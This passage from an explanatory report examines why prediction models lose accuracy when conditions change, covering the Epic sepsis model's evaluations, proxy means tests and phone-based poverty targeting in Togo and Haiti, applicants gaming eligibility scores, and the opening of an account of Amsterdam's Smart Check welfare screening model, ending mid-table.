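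If the model estimated risk correctly for each kind of patient and hospitals simply had more high-risk patients, the change was a covariate shift, and precision would have risen. But a patient with COVID-19 may have the fever and fast breathing of bacterial sepsis without the same risk of developing it, which would be a concept shift. It also became less clear what counted as a correct alert, because hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. An alert could correctly identify a dangerously ill COVID-19 patient and still prompt the wrong treatment.

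The limited evidence on ranking accuracy doesn't show a collapse. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite a large difference in alerts. They obtained an AUC of 0.62 for Michigan stays between October 2018 and December 2020, almost the same as the 0.63 from data collected before the pandemic. However, about two-thirds of that period also came before the pandemic, so the overall AUC could hide a fall confined to the first wave.

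### A weak ranking before the pandemic

The AUC of 0.63 comes from 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the cut-off of 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a precision of 12%. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709).

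Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It also said their cut-off was low and would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one.

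The objection about the cut-off is weak. The value of 6 was within Epic's own range, and Michigan used it in practice. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUC would have been the same. Epic's point about tuning is stronger if tuning includes refitting the model to local patients, because refitting can change how the model ranks patients.

The researchers and Epic also cited the same 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers saw this as a small benefit. Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 people whom staff might otherwise have missed, and said this was its purpose. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them.

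### Why the developer's figure was higher

Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had measured different things. This difference in definitions is a measurement shift in the outcome.

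A sepsis model's measured accuracy depends partly on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model, which Epic released in 2022, on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. With the same patients and the same scores, the AUC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's rules for treating sepsis. Changing the definition alone moved the AUC by up to 0.09, though the effect on the original model may have been different.

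Another explanation is that the model partly learned what clinicians already suspected. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors usually order once they think a patient has a serious infection. A model that uses the order can assign a high score and appear to predict sepsis without giving the doctor new information. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research by Kamran and colleagues, suspects other inputs also reflect clinicians' suspicions.

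Kamran and colleagues tested this idea on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays by changing which of a patient's scores counted. They used the highest score up to discharge, then the highest before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, then the highest before staff ordered anything that indicated treatment, such as antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen).

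| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so most of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act.

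Some of the drop has other causes. The researchers also built a simple model that used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, and no orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, because less is known about a patient early in a stay. The Epic model's AUC fell by more, 0.15 compared with 0.09, which suggests that it relied on clinicians' actions, but less than the 0.15 fall alone would indicate. The method also tends to rank patients with sepsis too low, because it compares patients by their highest score, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of scores. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, time for about 15 scores, while a patient who never became septic or needed treatment could have hundreds.

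A model that relies on clinicians' suspicion would give doctors little early warning even at the hospitals where Epic developed it, so this flaw isn't itself a distribution shift. But it can cause the model to fail at another hospital if doctors there order tests and antibiotics at different times.

The third likely cause is that Michigan's patients differ from those in Epic's data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the original model in the background at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis and method of evaluation at each. Its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a difference as large as that between Epic's and Michigan's results. Differences in local patients and ways of working could therefore explain most of the disagreement, and so could the choice of which scores to count.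 Measuring how much each cause contributed would require applying Epic's original definition and timing to Michigan's patients.

### Why clinical models often fail at a new hospital

Diagnostic models were failing at new hospitals before sepsis alert software existed. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model linking symptoms to disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Researchers who tried again with three hospitals found that the probabilities linking symptoms to diseases differed between hospitals. Twenty years later, Tim de Dombal, another pioneer of computer diagnosis, doubted that a system built on one hospital's data could ever work at others.

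Developers can prevent some of these failures by not fitting chance patterns, keeping information from after the diagnosis out of the inputs, and making sure that different hospitals define an outcome or code a laboratory test in the same way. Epic's use of billing codes is one of these preventable failures.

Other differences remain even if the developers make no mistakes. Hospitals serve people with different diets, ages and illnesses, so the causes of disease vary. Their records also depend on which tests staff order and when. Staff usually order a test because they suspect something, but local habits, equipment and payment rules also affect their decisions. A flexible model can learn from the fact that a test was ordered at the weekend or by a particular doctor, which is useful where the model was built but may be misleading elsewhere.

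Removing such inputs makes a model more stable but less accurate, because those inputs carry real information. Adding a new hospital's records to the training data often restores performance there, but the model may still do badly at a third hospital. One proposal is to use a local model to infer a patient's condition from the hospital's records and a shared model to predict disease from that condition. The local model would still need to be fitted at each hospital. Nobody appears to have measured how much transfer failure comes from avoidable errors and how much from real differences between hospitals, so the evidence does not show that every clinical model must fail at a new hospital.

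The original Epic model's performance varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and calculated an average AUC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning almost none of the variation between results was due to chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

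The largest of these comparisons covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. A narrower range of risk among these patients would also lower the AUC. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these features, which tend to occur together at large referral centres.

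### The revised model

Epic began developing a new version in February 2021, before the unfavourable Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

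Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 in 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025, after each of the four health systems had trained it locally. For comparison, they set the cut-off at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
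| Cut-off that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than the original at every system. At the same hit rate, the original's precision was only 7% to 14%. Even with local training, the same cut-off caught different shares of cases at different systems. Epic's recommended cut-off of 25 for a first evaluation would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

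The differences in precision partly reflect how common sepsis was. An alert at MetroHealth multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15, compared with about 5 in Oregon, but its precision was lower because sepsis was rarer there.

The new AUCs are not directly comparable with the old 0.63, because the Michigan study covered patients admitted to hospital and the new ones include emergency visits. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 for all patients, 68% of whom went home from the emergency department, and 0.75 for those admitted from that department. People with minor problems are easy to tell apart from those with sepsis, which also helps explain why the score worked best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care.

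Version 2 appears to depend less on clinicians' suspicion. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of performance before treatment, but their AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell to 0.75 when they left out scores recorded after the first lactate order. A lactate order was the first sign of suspicion in almost half of the Michigan cases that Kamran and colleagues examined.

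False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. At Mass General Brigham, precision did not exceed 50% at any cut-off.

Three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system, near Boston, tested version 2 without local training in 2024. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 based on each patient's highest score, similar to the result at hospitals that had trained the model locally. The researchers also tested, hour by hour, how well recent scores separated patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours from those who would not. The average AUC was only 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one.

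The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, since a nurse has to judge an alert when it appears, without knowing whether the patient's score will go higher. Still, the other two evaluations also judged scores one at a time and got AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within 4 to 12 hours. Local training may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so the model's AUC didn't rise if it ranked newly arrived patients above those who had been in hospital for days, who are at lower risk.

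Better rankings don't necessarily help patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the original model improved outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They warn that staff who look harder for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis didn't get antibiotics any sooner when their hospital used the model.

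Dutta and colleagues tracked version 2 weekly for five and a half months in 2024 and found no decline in its AUC. Neither that period nor those of the other two evaluations included a change in the mix of patients as abrupt as the first wave of COVID-19. A sudden influx of very sick patients would probably increase version 2's alerts too, because its inputs include vital signs and laboratory results that worsen in many severe illnesses. A hospital that had chosen its cut-off in a quiet year could then face the same surge in workload as in 2020, even if version 2 still ranked patients well.

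## Ranking households by poverty from surveys and phone records

Many anti-poverty programmes rank households using facts that are years old, whereas the Epic sepsis score uses measurements that are minutes or hours old. Governments in poorer countries seldom know what people earn, because so much work is informal or on family farms, so they estimate poverty from traits that an interviewer can record in a short visit. Some have begun to estimate it from how people use their mobile phones.

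In these systems, the formula and the facts about each household can go out of date separately, so researchers can investigate which does more harm. This was not possible in the mortgage and sepsis studies.

### How a proxy means test works

A proxy means test predicts what a household consumes from traits that are easier to observe. Programmes in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). To build it, a statistics office surveys some 5,000 to 20,000 households in detail about everything they spend and consume. Analysts then fit a regression:

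log(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The inputs x₁, x₂ and so on are 10 to 50 household traits, such as roof material, toilet type, number of children and whether the family owns a motorbike. Interviewers then visit all households that might qualify, in a "sweep", and record only these traits in a register. The formula gives each household a score, which is its predicted consumption, and aid goes to the households with the lowest scores.

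A hypothetical formula adds 0.25 to a household's score if it owns a motorbike and subtracts 0.10 for each extra family member. The score is the natural logarithm of predicted consumption per person, so owning a motorbike raises the prediction by 28%. If a family has two more children and sells its motorbike, its score should fall by 0.45, which lowers predicted consumption per person by 36%. But the register still shows the smaller family with the motorbike until the next sweep.

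Researchers usually judge these tests by a targeting error rate. Suppose a programme has places for 30% of households and is meant to reach the poorest 30%. Each place that goes to a better-off household leaves out one poor household, so the share of places given to the wrong households equals the share of poor households missed. In the terms defined earlier, precision and the hit rate are equal, and the error rate is 1 minus either. Choosing households at random would give an error rate of 70%.

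### Ranking phone users in Togo

When COVID-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of poor households and no time to build one. Its emergency cash programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, whom it identified by their occupations in the voter register. Later that year, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly to expand to the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, and had enough money to pay 29% of those who registered. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programme chose these recipients.

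The researchers picked the cantons using wealth estimates from satellite images. To rank people within them, they surveyed 8,915 phone users in September 2020 and obtained records of their calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. From these records they calculated about a thousand inputs per person, including the number of contacts, the share of calls made at night and the number of phone towers used. They trained a gradient-boosting model, the same type as the revised sepsis model, to predict poverty from these inputs and then used it to score every subscriber.

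A phone interview was too short to measure consumption, so the researchers used a proxy means test as their measure of true poverty. The phone model was therefore predicting the output of another model, which explained about 48% of the variation in consumption in an earlier national survey.

Measured this way, choosing people by phone score reached 47% of the poorest 29%, compared with 39% for choosing the poorest prefectures, 33% for choosing the poorest cantons and 30% for choosing at random. In a simulated national programme, for which the researchers had consumption data, the phone scores reached 50% and a new proxy means test reached 63%. The AUCs were 0.73 and 0.85. This AUC differs slightly from the one defined earlier because the researchers changed the definition of "poor" along with the number of programme places.

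Scoring households from phone records costs less than surveying them. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues compared targeting methods in Bangladesh and Togo. They found that proxy means tests were the most accurate, but that phone scores were more cost-effective when a programme's budget was small relative to the number of households it had to screen.

The Togo team also tested how well the phone scores would have worked with older data. They took a model fitted to the 2018–2019 national survey and applied it to people from the 2020 survey, using either their current phone records or those from 2019. Precision fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over choosing whole prefectures. Some of the loss may come from differences between the surveys other than their age, since interviewers carried out the earlier one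 in person and across the whole country.

Old phone records also left some people out, a problem that precision doesn't measure. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been on the network in 2019, so a programme relying on the older records could not have scored their owners. Even with records up to September 2020, 27% of people who registered that November and December had no usable history, perhaps because many had bought a new SIM card or registered with a spare one.

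### Separating stale data from a stale model

The best evidence on how fast proxy means tests become outdated comes from *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023). The study used surveys from Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda that covered the same households three to five times between 2008 and 2019. Each survey recorded both consumption and the traits that a register would contain.

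When the model and the household data were both new, the error rate for a programme aimed at the poorest 30% averaged 37.1%. It rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each year that neither was updated, which would bring it to about 46% after five years. Governments typically update both every five to eight years. In a programme the size of Mexico's PROGRESA, which paid 2.6 million households, a five-year delay would exclude about 200,000 more poor households and pay better-off ones instead.

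Repeated surveys let the researchers measure the effects of an outdated model and outdated data separately. In Uganda, where the surveys ran from 2009 to 2015, they could test an outdated model by fitting the formula to 2009 data, applying it to the traits that households reported in 2015, and comparing the ranking with 2015 consumption. To test outdated data, they could fit the formula to 2015 data but apply it to traits from 2009. The benchmark in both cases was a model fitted to 2015 data, applied to 2015 traits, and compared with 2015 consumption. They always fitted the model to a random three-quarters of the households and tested it on the rest, and they repeated this 100 times.

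Across all countries and combinations of years, they summarised the results in one equation. If the household data are u years old and the model is v years old, the extra error in percentage points is

extra error = 1.85u + 0.65v − 0.15uv

In the first year, stale data do almost three times as much damage as a stale model. Because of the equation's last term, the total damage when both are stale differs from the sum of the two. The table applies the equation to three options for a programme that has gone five years without an update.

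| What the programme updates | Age of household data | Age of model | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 5 years | 8.8 points |
| The model only | 5 years | New | 9.3 points |
| The household data only | New | 5 years | 3.3 points |

Refitting the model without updating the household data doesn't help here. According to the equation, it stops helping once the data are about four years old. This is probably because a new model learns what a metal roof or a television indicates today, which may differ from what it indicated when the data were collected. The researchers conclude that the model should come from the same period as the data, even when both are old. The four-year figure is uncertain because the equation combines data from six very different countries, where the yearly rise in errors ranged from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda.

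Old data matter so much partly because programmes define poverty by consumption per person, which changes directly when someone is born, someone dies or a grown child leaves. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock cite an analysis of Rwandan data in which 87% of households changed size within four years. The effect of old data is closer to a measurement shift than to a covariate shift, which is their term for it, because the recorded value differs from the current one by whatever has changed since the interview. This error grows each year, and the simulations described earlier showed that extra random error in an input lowers ranking accuracy.

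The three-to-one ratio holds only for measures of ranking. It also appears in the rank correlation between predicted and actual consumption, which falls by 0.035 a year with stale data and 0.012 with a stale model. R², the share of variation in consumption that the predictions explain, falls by similar amounts in the two cases, 0.054 and 0.048 a year. Unlike rank correlation, R² also falls when predictions are too high or too low for everyone, for example because the whole country has become richer. A stale model may therefore get the level of consumption badly wrong and still rank households fairly well.

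More flexible methods did not slow the decline in accuracy. Gradient boosting started with a lower error rate, 34.8%, but that rate rose by 1.9 percentage points a year. At those rates it would stay more accurate than the standard regression for about nine years, so it is still the better choice, but it needs updating just as often.

The study follows only households that took part in every survey round, so it leaves out families that formed later or dropped out, whose records would be missing or probably the most out of date. Tanzania's sample had only 424 households. Aiken's website lists the study as a working paper. A one-page summary that Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock published in August 2023 covers four African countries and reports the same rise of 1.7 points a year, from a higher starting point of 42.4%. Findings from earlier single-country studies vary more. A study of Bolivia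 found that using a three-year-old model had no effect, while one of Burkina Faso found that errors rose by 2 points a year when neither the data nor the model was updated.

*Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that a proxy means test in Burkina Faso identified poor households 14% more accurately than their communities did at the time of the survey, but that the communities were later more accurate.

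### How often an update pays for itself

An update costs money that could go to poor households. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock used published costs to estimate a sweep at about $13.31 per household in the register and a new consumption survey at $3.33, in dollars adjusted for local prices. They compared 100 update schedules, weighing these costs against the benefits that go to the wrong households as the scores age.

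A simplified version gives nearly the same answers. Let c be the cost of updating both, B the average yearly benefit per registered household, and d the yearly rise in the error rate. If a programme updates every n years, its scores are on average (n − 1)/2 years old, so the yearly cost per household is

c/n + dB(n − 1)/2

This is lowest when

n = √(2c / dB)

With c = $16.64 and d = 0.017, Colombia's programmes, which had a budget of $184 per registered household in 2015, should update every 3.3 years. The interval is 9.9 years for Benin, with a budget of $20 per household, and about one year for Mexico, with $1,465. In the full simulation, the recommended intervals are 3 years for Colombia, 10 for Benin and 1 for Mexico. For most of the 13 countries examined, the recommended interval is one to three years, which is much more frequent than usual.

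The calculation counts each misdirected dollar as one dollar lost, although a dollar matters more to a very poor family than to a slightly less poor one. When the researchers accounted for this difference, the best schedules became somewhat more frequent still.

### The Haiti panel

Phone records are updated continually, so using them should remove the larger of the two problems and leave only the ageing of the model. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) tested this with 505 phone users in Haiti. Interviewers asked them about their possessions in person in 2018 and by phone in April 2021. The researchers combined 14 items, such as a fridge, a fan and a car, into a wealth index, and predicted it from four months of phone records close to each survey.

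| Model fitted to | Tested on | People in the test | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 survey | 2018 wealth | Left out of the fitting | 0.411 |
| 2018 survey | 2021 wealth | The same people the model was fitted to | 0.356 |
| 2021 survey | 2021 wealth | Left out of the fitting | 0.306 |

A model refitted to the 2021 data did worse than the old one, so the fall in rank correlation from 0.411 to 0.356 can't simply be attributed to the old model's age. The abstract obscures this by describing the old model as 15–30% less accurate than one trained on the later survey. That range instead roughly matches the old model's own decline between 2018 and 2021, which was 13% by rank correlation and 32% by R².

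The six-country study avoided this problem by always comparing an old model with a new one on the same year's outcomes. By that method, the Haitian model did not decay, and it outperformed its replacement by 0.05.

However, the old model had an unfair advantage because the researchers fitted it to all 505 people and then tested it on the same people in 2021. With so few people and hundreds of inputs, a model partly memorises individuals. If a wealthy man had an unusual calling pattern in 2018, the model learned to link that pattern with wealth. In 2021 he was probably still fairly wealthy and calling in much the same way. The model might have done worse on new people. A fair test would use cross-validation, as the Chicago study did, so that no version of the old model scored people it had been fitted to.

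The clearest comparison in the table is between 0.411 and 0.306. Each model was new when it was tested on people who weren't in its training data, so the drop can't come from an old model. Either wealth had become harder to predict or phone records had become less informative, and both are plausible. The later survey took place by phone, and the items that distinguish rich from poor had shifted, with the share of households owning electrical appliances rising from 25% to 54%. Haitians were also moving their conversations to WhatsApp, so phone records no longer showed whom they contacted there or how often, and refitting a model can't recover that missing information.

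Chance could also explain much of the pattern. With 505 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.08, which is larger than the gap between the old model and either of the others. The people who stayed in the panel were wealthier and better educated than those who dropped out, so the results may not apply to the poorest subscribers, who matter most for cash aid. The Haitian data show that phone scores ranked people less well in 2021 than in 2018, at least in this sample, but they don't show how much of the loss an update could have prevented. A later section covers methods for finding the cause of such a decline.

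### Inputs that do not respond to a shock

Repeating a survey can update stale household data, but it doesn't help if the recorded traits stay the same when a family becomes poor. Suppose two taxi drivers have the same kind of house, the same number of children and the same education. One loses all his work in a lockdown, and the other gets a delivery contract. An interviewer who visits both the following week records identical traits, so the model gives them the same score.

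Proxy means tests are designed in a way that misses short-term changes in income. *Shooting a Moving Target* (2024) describes them as models of the permanent part of income and notes that household income fluctuates even when the data are up to date.

The World Bank has studied the consequences for national poverty rates. Full consumption surveys take place only about once every seven years in low-income countries, so statisticians fill the gaps by fitting a model to the last full survey and applying it to a shorter one. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* (2026) compares such estimates with the results of later full surveys:

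| Country and period | Actual poverty rate | Estimate from slow-moving traits | Estimate with fast-changing inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, COVID-19 lockdowns | Rose from 18.5% to 21.9% | A fall | 21.2% |
| Afghanistan, 2011/12 to 2016/17 | Rose from 38.3% to 54.5% | 34% to 43% | 53.3% |

The fast-changing inputs include whether the household ate meat or sugar in the past week and how it rates its own economic situation. The last column uses ordinary regression, but random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks failed in much the same way without the fast-changing inputs. In Rwanda, where the economy was growing, all the models did well without them because housing and possessions improved along with consumption.

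The reason is simple to write down. Let s be the amount by which a shock has lowered a household's log consumption:

log(consumption) = a + bx − s + random error

The old model predicts a + bx. A shock that affects all households equally therefore makes the estimated poverty rate too low but leaves their order unchanged. If the shock affects some households more than others, the model also ranks them in the wrong order. The World Bank's results are for the overall poverty rate, so they show that the models missed the average shock but not how many households were ranked wrongly.

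Adding fast-changing inputs works only if their link to consumption holds during the crisis. The paper behind these results, *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, 2026), shows that estimating a poverty rate requires the whole distribution of consumption among households with the same inputs to stay stable, not just the average. Some foods are misleading inputs because people eat more of them as they become poorer.

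*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that phone records solve the problem, even though phone use changes from day to day. The study used models to predict several measures of hardship from phone records in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The table shows the lowest and highest correlation between predicted and actual values across the countries.

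| What the model predicts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Index of possessions | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Phone records are best at identifying long-term wealth, which proxy means tests already capture, and worst at identifying the kinds of hardship that can appear within weeks. The study has only one survey per country, so it can't test whether the models become less accurate over time or whether they can detect that a particular person has become poorer. Accuracy improved rapidly as the training data grew to about 1,000 to 2,000 people and more slowly after that, so a model fitted to 505 people, as in Haiti, was bound to be unreliable.

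Accuracy also depended on who was in the sample. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation for possessions was 0.44 to 0.60 nationwide but only 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people. Much of the nationwide correlation comes from distinguishing city dwellers from villagers, which doesn't help a programme that works only in villages.

These results also limit what the Novissi evaluation could find. The government wanted to reach the poorest people, and the researchers trained their model to find them. But their measure of true poverty was itself a proxy means test, based largely on possessions and demographic traits. If a market trader had lost her income in the lockdown but kept her radio and motorbike, the test would have counted her as no poorer, and a phone score that overlooked her would have looked correct. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues suggest training a future model to find the people whose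 consumption has fallen most, which would require surveying the same people before and after a crisis.

### Changing the inputs to get the aid

A score that decides who receives money gives people a reason to alter the facts it is based on. Colombia has used a poverty score since the 1990s to decide who qualifies for social programmes, and local authorities conducted the interviews. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that after local officials obtained the scoring formula, a suspiciously large number of households scored just below the cut-off and few scored just above it. The difference was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were involved.

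Economists use the term bunching for an excess of households just below the cut-off. It is a useful sign that the ranking is failing because an agency can see it without knowing anyone's true income. Actual poverty should not change abruptly at a number that an administrator chose. If a smooth curve would put about 800 households one point below the cut-off and 800 one point above, but the actual counts are 1,000 and 600, then roughly 200 households have probably moved from above the cut-off to below it.

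Bunching depends on people knowing where the cut-off is. If a programme fills a fixed number of places starting with the lowest scores, nobody knows in advance which score will be low enough, so anyone who cheats has a reason to lower their score as far as they can. The false scores then spread out, and the histogram may show nothing unusual. The harm to others is more direct, because each household that cheats its way in takes a place from another.

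Aiken, Bellue and colleagues warn that people might game a simple phone-based rule, such as paying those who spend least on calls and texts, if a programme used it repeatedly. They could use their phones less for a few months or register with a second SIM card. People in Togo had little chance to do this, because the model used phone records up to September 2020 and rural registration began in November. Applicants to a second round would have had time to change their phone use.

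Gaming can lower people's scores without changing their ranking. Suppose that a model gives an input the weight b, that the expense or inconvenience of changing the input by m is cm²/2, and that each point off the score is worth r to the person. Changing the input by m then gains the person rbm, and they do best with m = rb/c, which lowers the score by rb²/c. If c is the same for everyone, all scores fall by the same amount and the order stays the same. If some people can change the input more easily than others, their scores fall further and the order can change. These differences in how far scores fall grow with the square of the weight.

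This suggests giving less weight to behaviour that is easy to change, even if it predicts poverty well. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested the idea in a field experiment in Kenya. They estimated how hard it was for people to change different kinds of phone use and built those estimates into the model. When people had a reason to manipulate their scores and knew the rules, these models produced better decisions than standard ones. If nobody tries to manipulate the scores, such a model is somewhat less accurate than a standard one.

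The inputs that change fastest in a crisis may also be the easiest to falsify. An interviewer can see a metal roof but can't check whether a family ate meat last week. People have little reason to lie about this in an anonymous survey, and the World Bank's results come from such surveys. But if the same question were part of an application for cash aid, families would soon learn which answer helps them qualify. An agency could avoid this problem by using the anonymous answers to decide how much aid each district needs, and choosing households within the district by other means.

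## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare screening model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which applications for welfare benefits deserved a closer look. It used records of people whom city staff had already investigated, whereas statistics offices fit proxy means tests to surveys of ordinary households. In early tests, the original version wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. After one correction, the model passed the city's main fairness test, but in a live pilot in 2023 it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

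*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that independent evaluations of public-sector models in use are still few. Amsterdam is an exception because it gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Data-protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The totals cover three datasets, both the original and corrected models, and eight ways of dividing applicants by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood.

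### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep applicants from falling into debt by having to repay benefits they were not entitled to.

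Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form, this kind of model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of being worth investigating = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, so the effect of, say, a person's assets can rise and then level off. Staff can plot the curves and see how much each input added to someone's score.

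The 15 inputs included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged every application with a score above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

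### Training on people already under suspicion

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of benefit claimants.

Selecting cases in this way can raise the base rate and also make a risk factor look like a sign of low risk. In a hypothetical city, 10,000 people apply for benefits. Of the 1,000 with several recorded addresses, 10% have made a serious error, compared with 5% of the other 9,000. Caseworkers investigate everyone with several addresses and find 100 errors in 1,000 cases. They investigate the others only if something in the documents looks wrong, and find 150 errors in 300 cases. In the investigation records, the error rate is therefore 10% for people with several addresses and 50% for everyone else. A model fitted to those records would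 treat several addresses as a sign of low risk, although applicants with several addresses are twice as likely as the others to have made a serious error. The model would also pass a test on other past investigations, because caseworkers selected those cases in the same way.

Caseworkers also read documents and formed impressions that the 15 inputs don't capture. As with the mortgage lenders' unrecorded checks, the same inputs could therefore go with a different level of risk in the old records than among new applicants, so the change is at least partly a concept shift.

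The labels were also unreliable. The city acknowledged that they depended on subjective judgement. If staff had wrongly labelled non-Dutch people more often than others, the model would have learned to repeat the mistake.

### The false positive share

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants.

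To judge fairness, the city compared groups by their false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. In the notation used earlier, with π as the group's base rate and f as its false-alarm rate,

false positive share = (1 − π)f

The city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Staff can also calculate it without knowing whom the model missed.

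Lighthouse published percentages for the original model's results among Dutch and non-Dutch nationals. The table shows them as counts per 1,000 people in each group.

| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
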